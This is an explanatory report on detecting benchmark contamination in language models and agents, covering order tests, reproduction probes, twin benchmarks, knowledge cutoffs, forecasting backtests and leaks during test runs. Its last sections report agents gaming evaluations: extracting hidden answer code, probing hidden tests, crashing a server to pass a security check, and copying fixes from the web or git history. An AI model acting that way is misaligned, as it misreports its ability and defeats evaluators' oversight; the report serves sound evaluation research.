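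The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the items was equally likely to be the published one. Numbered items break this assumption, because any model assigns a higher probability to 1, 2, 3 than to 2, 3, 1. Items ordered by difficulty or grouped by subject may break it too. Testers seldom know how a benchmark was arranged, so Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle the items before publication and say that they did.

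With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/100, so stronger evidence requires many more shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into sections, compare the published order in each section with the average of its shuffled versions, and combine the results in a standard statistical test. This version can give extremely small p-values with far less computation.

The method was tested on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text into which ten test sets had been inserted. It detected every test set that appeared ten or more times. It missed all three that appeared only once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

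Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few low p-values will turn up by chance among nearly 40 tests, and they themselves place the result at the edge of significance.

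The order test is poorly suited to contest solutions. People usually publish them one at a time, on separate pages, so there is no common order to learn. A five-problem contest also has only 120 possible orders, and organisers often arrange the problems roughly by difficulty, which violates the test's assumption that all orders are equally likely. The test works best for a large benchmark that circulates as a single file.

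### Asking the model to reproduce the test

Anyone who can use a model can run a reproduction probe on it. The tester gives the model part of a test item, such as its opening words or its reference number, and compares the answer with the original. The completion test that exposed Qwen2.5's memory of MATH-500 was a reproduction probe. It also included newer problems for comparison, which was important because without them a tester can't tell recitation from a good guess at predictable text.

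*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) refines the probe into a membership test that doesn't need the model's probabilities. The test measures how many n-grams the model's output shares with the text in question, so it can be used on closed models. Some of the paper's evidence comes from WikiMIA and an updated version, WikiMIA-24, and the paper acknowledges that both probably suffer from the date problem.

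In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that used reproduction probes. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. The project's own fix, known as the gold patch, is public, and so is the later code that contains it.

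OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps arrived in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and added it. It had evidently learned about later versions of Django.

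For the wider audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's reference number, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could vary its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Finally, OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples the company published.

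The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the reference number of a Django task. It returned details of the description and the exact change to the code, including the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right function and produced the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password. Nothing in the fragment mentioned passwords.
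- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short account of a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, and quoted a comment and the lines below it word for word.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, since a reference number reveals almost nothing about the repair. The Claude example is weaker because the lines Claude quoted came from the older code, and the repair deleted them. Its answer shows that it had memorised part of Astropy's older code, which any agent receives at the start of the task, but doesn't by itself show that Claude had memorised the repair.

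OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It did not publish how many tasks showed strong evidence of this exposure, or an estimate of how many points it added to any score. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, as a partial comparison. It found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

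### The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

The same audit also found flaws in the benchmark's tasks that are unrelated to training data. OpenAI took the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of these tasks.

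In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One task in a code-checking tool requires a new function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that the description left out. In one case, the original fix resolved three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description explains only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

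The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with. Broken tests are one reason models struggle, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

The two problems make each other worse. A model that has never seen the repair must guess a name or a requirement to pass a flawed test, which lowers its score, while a model that remembers the repair doesn't have to guess. If those 82 tasks can't be solved without having seen the repair, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The ceiling is approximate because a lucky guess may solve some of the 82, but a further rise of a few points could easily have come from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do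 the same.

### Rewritten twins

Another test that needs only the model's answers is to write a new version of the benchmark, as similar as possible to the old one, and compare the scores. A model that does better on the old version has benefited from exposure to it.

The best-known example is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to find out how far models had memorised GSM8K. They hired people to write new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and had others check the answers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, chosen to match GSM8K in the size of the answers.

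A twin benchmark is only useful if it's as hard as the original, so the researchers checked this. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and offered a reward for spotting the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from the twin, which suggests the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, whose training data dated from before GSM8K came out in 2021, also did about equally well on both.

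Some newer models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did worse on them at nearly every size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even the models with clear drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of them. Those models are now old, and the results are not evidence about the systems that have beaten human teams since 2025.

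A twin measures how much exposure raised the score, not whether exposure occurred. The Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores barely dropped on the twin. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability, as a model that had not been trained on the text would. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the solutions reached it indirectly, through synthetic data. Across all the models, the size of the drop was only loosely related to the probability of the GSM8K text.

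For a comparison with human teams, it is usually more useful to know how much seeing the solutions affected the model's score. Measuring that requires a twin, a new set of problems that closely matches the original, and a good one is hard to make. School arithmetic is easy to imitate, but a new problem for a programming final takes an expert a long time to write, and nobody can be sure it is as hard as the original. Small contests also have too few problems. Even with the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and the 1,205 of its twin, the two scores of a model with 90% accuracy could differ by about 2.3 points through luck alone. With five problems in each set, only an enormous difference could be distinguished from luck.

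Some evaluators skip the rewriting and compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. This takes less work, but it assumes that the newer tasks are as hard as the older ones and that the cutoff date is right.

### Comparing the submitted code

An evaluator can compare a program written by an agent with published solutions. Renaming the variables is enough to defeat a plain text comparison. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the use of Dolos, which converts each program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its structure. In the tree, a loop that adds up prices looks the same as a loop that adds up weights. Dolos then looks for short sequences that two trees share.

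The evaluator scores each pair of programs for similarity and examines the highest-scoring pairs. This method needs no access to the model, and it also works if the agent found the solution on the web during the run. It suits contests whose entrants publish their code. The MLE-bench paper, which introduces a benchmark of past Kaggle contests, uses it alongside contamination experiments.

High similarity does not prove copying, because two people who implement the same textbook algorithm will write similar programs, especially if the programs are short. The evaluator therefore needs to know how similar independent human solutions are to each other. Low similarity is even weaker evidence that the agent had not seen a solution, since an agent that learned the winning idea from a write-up can write its own code for it, and finding the idea is most of the difficulty in a hard contest.

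### Who can test a closed model

Most agents that have beaten human teams run on closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, so several of the tests are open only to the developer.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram search, search by meaning | The training data | The developer |
| Canary string, as a filter | The training data | The developer |
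| Canary string, as a probe | The model's answers | Any user |
| Min-K% and similar scores | The probability of each token in a chosen text | The developer, and outsiders only if the service provides these probabilities |
| Order test | The same probabilities, and the benchmark file in its published order | As for Min-K% |
| Reproduction probe | The model's answers | Any user |
| Rewritten twin | The model's answers and a set of new, matched tasks | Anyone who can write the tasks |
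| Code comparison | The agent's program and the known solutions | Whoever has the program |

A service may return some token probabilities but not all the ones a test needs. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K%++, an improved version of Min-K%, needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide. Reproduction probes also depend on what the service permits. OpenAI's auditors could write the opening words of a model's reply, and a user who can't do that may recover less. A model may also refuse to recite long passages because its developer trained it not to, and the tester may then wrongly conclude that it hasn't seen the text.

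Testing a closed model can also spoil the test, because testers have to send the problems to the company that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues had to do this to test commercial models on GSM1k. They believed the companies would not train on the problems, but they held back a few extra ones in case the rest leaked.

The developer can run every test in the table, but it has the most to gain from a result that shows no contamination. Outsiders have to take its word unless it lets an independent auditor search the training data.

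### What a negative result is worth

The more often a test catches real leaks, the more reassuring a negative result is. Suppose the probability of a leak is 50% before testing, and a weak test catches 30% of leaks and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean cases. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a leak falls only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or 42%. With a test that catches 95% of leaks and has the same false alarm rate, a negative result lowers the probability to 5%.

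For most of these tests, nobody knows the detection rate on a current commercial model. The experiments that measured it used small open models, and they suggest that it is low for text that appeared only once in the training data or was paraphrased. If an n-gram search of all the training data finds no matches, that is good evidence that the data contain no exact copies of the test, but poor evidence that they contain no paraphrases of the solutions.

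A positive result can be much stronger evidence. In the example, a positive result from the weak test raises the probability of a leak from 50% to 86%. If a model can recite a repair from a reference number, a leak of that task is even more likely, though this doesn't show how many other tasks leaked. For a comparison with people, the most reassuring negative result is an equal score on the twin and the original, because it limits how much a leak could have added to the score, whatever the model has read.

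## What a knowledge cutoff does and does not prove

Comparing a model's knowledge cutoff with the date of a task is one of the easiest checks for contamination, because a model cannot have learned a solution that nobody had published before its training ended. But both dates are less precise than they look.

### How a stated cutoff arises

Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that the model's answers about later events may be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers do not offer it as a guarantee that training data and test data are separate. The date may apply only to pretraining, and post-training can use newer material, such as users' ratings of the model's answers, which carries a little information about later events. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) note in *Data Contamination Through the Lens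 of Time* that OpenAI gave GPT-4 a cutoff of September 2021 but acknowledged training it on a small amount of later data. Some developers, including Mistral, have released models with no stated cutoff.

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable too. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023, which matched the company's documentation, and denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. The meeting may have been in its training data, with post-training teaching it to deny knowledge of anything after October. But in October the press had already discussed a possible November meeting, so the model may also have guessed.

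A system prompt can contain facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The one for Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly gave the date of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, even though the model's cutoff was November 2024. But a system prompt is unlikely to contain the solution to a contest problem. A bigger risk is that a developer replaces the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Most developers label each model version separately and don't change that version after release, so an evaluator can usually avoid this problem by recording the exact version.

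The release date is safer than the stated cutoff, because a fixed version of a model can't contain anything published after its release. Outsiders can also verify the release date. But using it excludes every task published between the cutoff and the release. Paleka and colleagues suggest skipping the first few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. They add that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so the skipped months may extend to the release date.

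### What a model knows from before its cutoff

A model's training data may also contain little about the period just before its cutoff. People go on writing about an event for years, so web pages collected in June contain only a small part of what people will eventually write about May.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how current several open models were. They collected about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they then computed the perplexity of every version, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff.

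For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia articles from March 2020. This was the correct date, since the dataset included three copies of Wikipedia from that month. The training data for RedPajama, a newer model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for articles from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, web crawls pick up many old pages as well as new ones. More than 80% of the Wikipedia texts in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Second, the developers' filters missed many near-duplicates, including two copies that differed only in spacing. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data. The model's knowledge still most closely matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020, because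 other websites had copied the articles.

This kind of effective cutoff is useful to someone who wants up-to-date tax advice. An evaluator worried about leaks needs a stricter cutoff, the date of the latest relevant material that tests can detect in the model. RedPajama's training data contained Wikipedia articles from 2023, even though the model matched the 2019 versions better, so its effective cutoff of mid-2019 would not rule out a leak from 2022.

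The study shows that one model can have different effective cutoffs for different kinds of material. A model might know last autumn's news but no contest solutions from the past two years, or the reverse if its developer bought a recent set of programming problems for post-training. In both cases, testing it on news events would not show how recent its knowledge of contest solutions is.

### The date of the solution

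The evaluator also has to establish when a solution to each task first became available. On Codeforces, this is almost the same as the contest date, because the site publishes every competitor's program once the contest ends. Other benchmarks can include tasks whose solutions were published years earlier. The repairs in SWE-bench Verified were already public when OpenAI assembled the benchmark, so a model trained before the benchmark existed could have learned them.

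An old problem can also be a post-cutoff task if it was still unsolved at the cutoff. Nature reports that an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem probably appeared many times in the model's training data, but if nobody had solved it before, there was no solution to memorise.

The same article describes First Proof, a test for which ten mathematicians each supplied a question they had already solved. The questions had not appeared in the research literature or on the internet. A solution that exists only in a mathematician's notes can't get into training data through web text, however old it is. Once the mathematician posts it or discusses it with a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations, the evaluator can no longer be sure that a model hasn't trained on it.

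### The before-and-after test

A model that scores lower on tasks from after its cutoff may have memorised the older solutions, or the newer tasks may be harder. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs a reference group that had no access to the solutions of either set, such as the people who took part in the contests. The excess drop is the model's drop minus the reference group's:

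excess drop = (model before − model after) − (reference before − reference after)

Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks from before its cutoff and 50% of those from after it, while the contestants solve 60% and 55%. The model's score fell by 20 points and the contestants' by five. The contestants' drop suggests that the newer tasks are somewhat harder, which would account for five of the model's 20 points. The other 15 points, the excess drop, are the estimated effect of having seen the older solutions.

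The estimate assumes that a change in difficulty affects the model and the reference group equally. If the organisers set more problems that require reading a diagram in later contests, a model might lose 20 points and people only five, even if no problems had leaked. If stronger people enter the later contests, their average holds up on harder problems, and the model's excess drop looks larger than it should. Using an older model as the reference, with training that ended before any of the tasks appeared, avoids the effect of changing contestants. The same tasks are also more likely to be hard for both models, but the older one may be too weak to solve many of them.

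The model's own 20-point drop could also be due to chance if there are too few tasks. With 100 tasks on each side of the cutoff, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about 13 points. With 30 tasks on each side, it is about 24 points, which is larger than the drop itself.

### Programming problems before and after 2021

Roberts and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Horace He had already reported an informal test in March 2023 that suggested a leak. In that test, GPT-4 solved all ten of the easiest Codeforces problems tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

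The study had no human reference group. It controlled for difficulty using Codeforces's rating of each problem. To look for a more specific sign of memorisation, Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on frequently mentioned problems, but only those published before its cutoff.

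GPT-4's results fit this prediction. Before the cutoff, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised its odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the effect was zero. Even before the cutoff the effect was small, since one step would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 51%.

An effect as large as 4.5% would have shown up in the newer problems, even if having less time to spread on GitHub made any effect harder to detect, because the margin of error was only about 1.4% either way. Popularity alone doesn't explain the result, because problems that are popular because they are easy would produce the same pattern on both sides of the cutoff. The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is much weaker. Its effect was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, with a margin of error wide enough that the two could be equal.

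The study also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final number without writing one, which makes recall a more likely explanation for a correct answer. For puzzles from before the cutoff, one step up in GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by 47.8%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 60%. Neither model solved any of the 73 newer puzzles, so there were no correct answers to compare, and the data can't show whether GitHub mentions helped after the cutoff.

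LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so evaluators can routinely restrict a test to problems released after a model's cutoff, as *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes. Evaluators have to use newer problems for each new model. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, makes the same point about the 2025 AIME, the American mathematics competition held on 6 and 12 February 2025. The exam reduces the risk of contamination only for models whose training data end before then, and most leading models in 2026 are newer than that.

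### AIME 2024 and the human line

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with people as the reference group. Most of the models could have seen the 2024 problems in training, but the 2025 problems were too recent for many of them.

To allow for differences in difficulty between the two exams, the researchers used the scores of human participants in both years. Suppose someone who did better than 90% of the participants scored 50% in 2025, and the same rank required 60% in 2024. A model that scored 50% in 2025 should then have scored about 60% in 2024. If it scored 75%, it beat the expected score by 15 points. Repeating this for every human rank gives a line of expected scores, and a model well above the line did suspiciously well on the older exam.

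Many models were above the line, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. On HMMT, a harder, less well-known competition, the gaps between the two years were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that many leading models had learned AIME 2024 problems in training, and suggest developers are less likely to have used HMMT.

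The weak point is again the assumption about difficulty. Each AIME has 30 problems, so 10 to 20 percentage points is three to six problems. All the models sat the same two exams, so the results above the line are not independent pieces of evidence. The models also have different strengths from people. Across all the models in MathArena, the average success rate was 68.6% in number theory but 48.8% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. If the 2025 exam had more problems of a kind that models find hard, all of them would rise above the human line without any leak.

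This could explain part of the usual gap, but not QwQ-Preview's, which was at least twice as large as the other models' on the same problems. The contrast with HMMT is also evidence of a leak. For a model released after February 2025, the test may miss a leak because the model could have seen both exams and scored higher on both.

The same caution applies to MathArena's comparison with people. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and 88.3% on the 2025 HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human participants. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after both competitions, so the dates don't rule out exposure. o3-mini is a cleaner case because OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025, before either exam. It scored 86.7% and 67.5%, about level with the top 1% rather than far ahead of them.

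### Old tasks that the model has not memorised

A task from before the cutoff may never have entered the training data, or may have appeared there once without the model retaining anything usable from it. Assuming that a model has memorised every old task is therefore a mistake. Discarding them all is safe but can waste good evidence.

One example is *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which asks models to prove 398 research-level results in theoretical computer science. It dates each result by its first appearance on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, and compares each model's success rates on results from before and after its assumed cutoff. The assumed cutoffs are 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof counts as a success if the benchmark's verifier accepts it after ten rounds of discussion.

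| Model and reasoning setting | Proved, before cutoff | Proved, after cutoff | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 high | 31 of 188 (16.5%) | 35 of 210 (16.7%) | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 xhigh | 38 of 188 (20.2%) | 34 of 210 (16.2%) | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol high | 53 of 262 (20.2%) | 26 of 136 (19.1%) | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol xhigh | 59 of 262 (22.5%) | 29 of 136 (21.3%) | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol max | 58 of 262 (22.1%) | 36 of 136 (26.5%) | +4.4 |

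The success rate fell slightly in three settings and rose in two. Even the strongest setting failed on 204 of the 262 older results, so being posted online before the assumed cutoff did not make a result easy.

These figures can't rule out a small leak, though one as large as QwQ-Preview's 40 points would be hard to miss. The 95% margin on each change is roughly eight or nine points. Without a reference group, we also can't tell whether the newer results were easier, which could hide a drop. The cutoffs are assumptions too, and if the real ones are later, the models may have seen some of the results in the "after" column.

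The result for these models may not hold for other kinds of tasks. A research proof usually appears in one paper, while hundreds of people may post solutions to a popular contest problem. Researchers therefore have to repeat the before-and-after test for each kind of task.

### New contests with old problems

A contest problem may have appeared on the web before the contest. Organisers try to be original, but there are only so many short problems with neat answers, and some turn up again. In those cases, a knowledge cutoff before the contest date is false reassurance, because the model could have learned from a solution posted years earlier.

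Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly on question-and-answer sites. The match for the first AIME problem is a Quora question about the number bases *b* for which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Anyone who has seen the answer needs only to recognise that the exam problem is the same. A search agent can miss matches, so eight is probably a minimum.

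Balunovic and colleagues say that the eight recycled problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. A rough calculation supports them. o3-mini's 86.7% is 26 of 30 problems, and the top 1% of people solved about 25.3. If the model and the people each solved all eight recycled problems, the model would have 18 of the other 22 (82%) and the people 17.3 (79%), so the two would still be about level.

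A reused problem would affect the result more in a contest with harder or fewer problems. The human contestants may have met the old version too, but nobody has read as many past problems as a large language model has been trained on. Organisers can reduce the risk by searching for earlier versions of each problem before the contest. Evaluators can search again afterwards and report the score without the problems that match.

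### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Researchers have also reported that language models match or outperform people at forecasting. Testing a model on future events can take months or years, so researchers often use a backtest. They choose a date in the past, usually just after the model's cutoff, limit the model to information from before that date, and ask about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues show that the answers can leak even if the model has no knowledge of the events.

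One leak comes from the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A 2025 backtest can include this question because she died in 2022. If she had still been alive in 2025, the question could not have been included, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model given the test's date can therefore infer that the answer is no, without any information about her health.

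Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had been settled early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. The effect on a score can be small. A forecaster who gets 70% of ordinary questions right and all the trivial ones would gain about one point from the trivial questions in the first dataset and three in the second. To prevent the leak, researchers can include a question only if they could have confirmed its answer by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be correct.

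Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a more serious problem. Newspapers seldom report what didn't happen, and the details in a question give the answer away. One question in such a dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged more than 90% of the dataset's questions too specific to have been asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers, simple programs that label each question yes or no, could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such shortcuts.

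Web search can also leak later information, because date filters do not reliably exclude it. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and a page's sidebar may show current news. For example, one search for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, covered only January through September 2024. It returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

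The ranking of search results can leak information even if every page is old. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently displayed results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Today's search engine may rank these results highly because people who look up Wuhan are now often interested in the institute, and a forecaster could infer from the ranking that the institute would become important. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but filtering pages by date would not remove such a bias. Researchers could use an older or simpler search method, but the results would be worse.

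Comparing models with people is also difficult because many of the questions come from prediction sites, where people publish their own probabilities. On Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model exposed to the crowd's estimate, in training or during the test, can match human forecasters by copying it. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the crowd's estimate openly and measuring how much the model improves on it.

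They did not show that any published result would fall if researchers closed these leaks. A model may not detect that it is in a backtest, or may not use the hints. They argue that the scores alone can't show whether it used them, and they recommend a final test on events that have not yet happened.

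## Keeping the solutions out of reach during the run

Suppose a model's training data end in January, a programmer publishes the fix for a software bug in March, and an evaluator gives the bug to an agent in June. The task is post-cutoff, so the model can't have learned the fix in training. But if the agent has a web browser, it can read the fix during the test.

Researchers call this search-time contamination. It is most serious in retrospective comparisons, where the winners' methods are already online and the agent can search for them. A live contest with new problems largely avoids it, although the agent may still reach an answer file or exploit the grading program.

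### Where an agent can find the answer

Evaluators have to close five routes, or at least log what the agent does on them:

- The open web holds write-ups of solutions, discussions of the tasks and copies of whole benchmarks.
- Package servers, from which programmers install software, may offer a later version of the code that the agent has to repair. Some agents in CAISI's logs installed such a version.
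- The version history supplied with a project may include changes from after the task's starting point, and the repair may be one of them.
- The container, the closed-off software environment in which the agent works, may hold answer files. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to a task.
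- The grading program may accept work that doesn't do the task, as it did when CAISI's agents passed a security test by crashing the server. It may also give away information. In another of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to learn about the hidden tests through its intermediate submissions.

Cutting off the network closes only the first two routes.

### Answers on the open web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and checked whether the agents retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face. The agents did so for 1% to 4% of questions across the three benchmarks, and for about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred fields. In one log, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark, and submitted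 the copy's answer instead.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. NIST cites this drop, which applies only to the affected questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a fall of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the total score by about half a point. A later abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* still reports a drop but gives no figure.

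Repeating the questions with the site blocked was important because the affected questions might have been easier or harder than the rest. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, blocking the site lowered one agent's accuracy on the affected questions, even though the agents had done no better on those questions than on the others.

The 3% figure is probably too low, since the check recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. But the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's previews.

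Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of the pages as well as their addresses. They tested an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks and had a language model judge whether the pages it read gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the pages gave away the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. The agent got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others, so dropping the leaked questions would lower its overall score of 87.3% by only two or three points.

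Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The evidence for that figure is weak. It matches the gap between the agent's full score (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions where its searches turned up no suspicious web address (20.8%), but seeing such an address didn't reliably help. On two other benchmarks, the agent did worse on the questions where one appeared. The judge found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to the score.

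A leak can also be common and barely raise scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leak could add little. Some of the 97% may come from memorised answers, though, since MedQA is an old benchmark.

### Repairs in a project's history

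Programmers usually keep a project in Git, a system that records every saved change, or commit. If the copy of the project supplied with a SWE-bench task includes later commits, the agent already has the fix on disk.

In September 2025, a report on SWE-bench's GitHub page showed that agents had found and used such commits. The maintainers said their code for removing the later history had missed some of it. They believed the flaw had affected only a small share of runs, mostly by recent models, but they had searched the old logs only quickly and had no automatic way to check them all.

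Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the maintainers then removed the later history from the benchmark's container images (the packaged copies of each test environment) and did further clean-up in early 2026. Evaluators who had downloaded the older images still had the flaw. One was Jain's own company, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool.

Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. It reported that Opus 4.8 had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor then removed the history and blocked the web except for package servers. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

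These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved many of the tasks it looked up. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, it solved about 32% of all tasks without looking up the repair. Under the stricter conditions it solved 73%. If it solved that same 32% again, it would also have solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose repairs it had previously looked up. This is a rough estimate, since results vary from run to run, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume the agent needed to look up every answer it retrieved.

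The drop may also overstate the effect of the leaks, because the restrictions removed documentation and history that a programmer would normally use. On the other hand, Cursor reported a larger drop for its own model than for any other on this benchmark, which goes against its commercial interest.

Retrieval also changed the models' ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% under the standard conditions, but they scored 71.6% and 75.2% under the stricter ones. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination in training rarely reorders models. But agents differ in how often they look for an answer and how well they find it, so a leak in the test environment can favour some of them much more than others.

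### The BrowseComp corrections

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions require long web searches, so an evaluator can't simply cut off the network. Anthropic first reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 86.81% of them correctly with several agents working together. In March 2026, the company ran an improved check on the transcripts and found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. According to the changelog in the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The model got eight right, and the corrected score was 86.57%.

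Marking all 11 answers wrong would have put the score at about 85.9%. That would have understated the model's ability, since it could evidently find most of the answers by legitimate research. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model got only five of its 11 flagged questions right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

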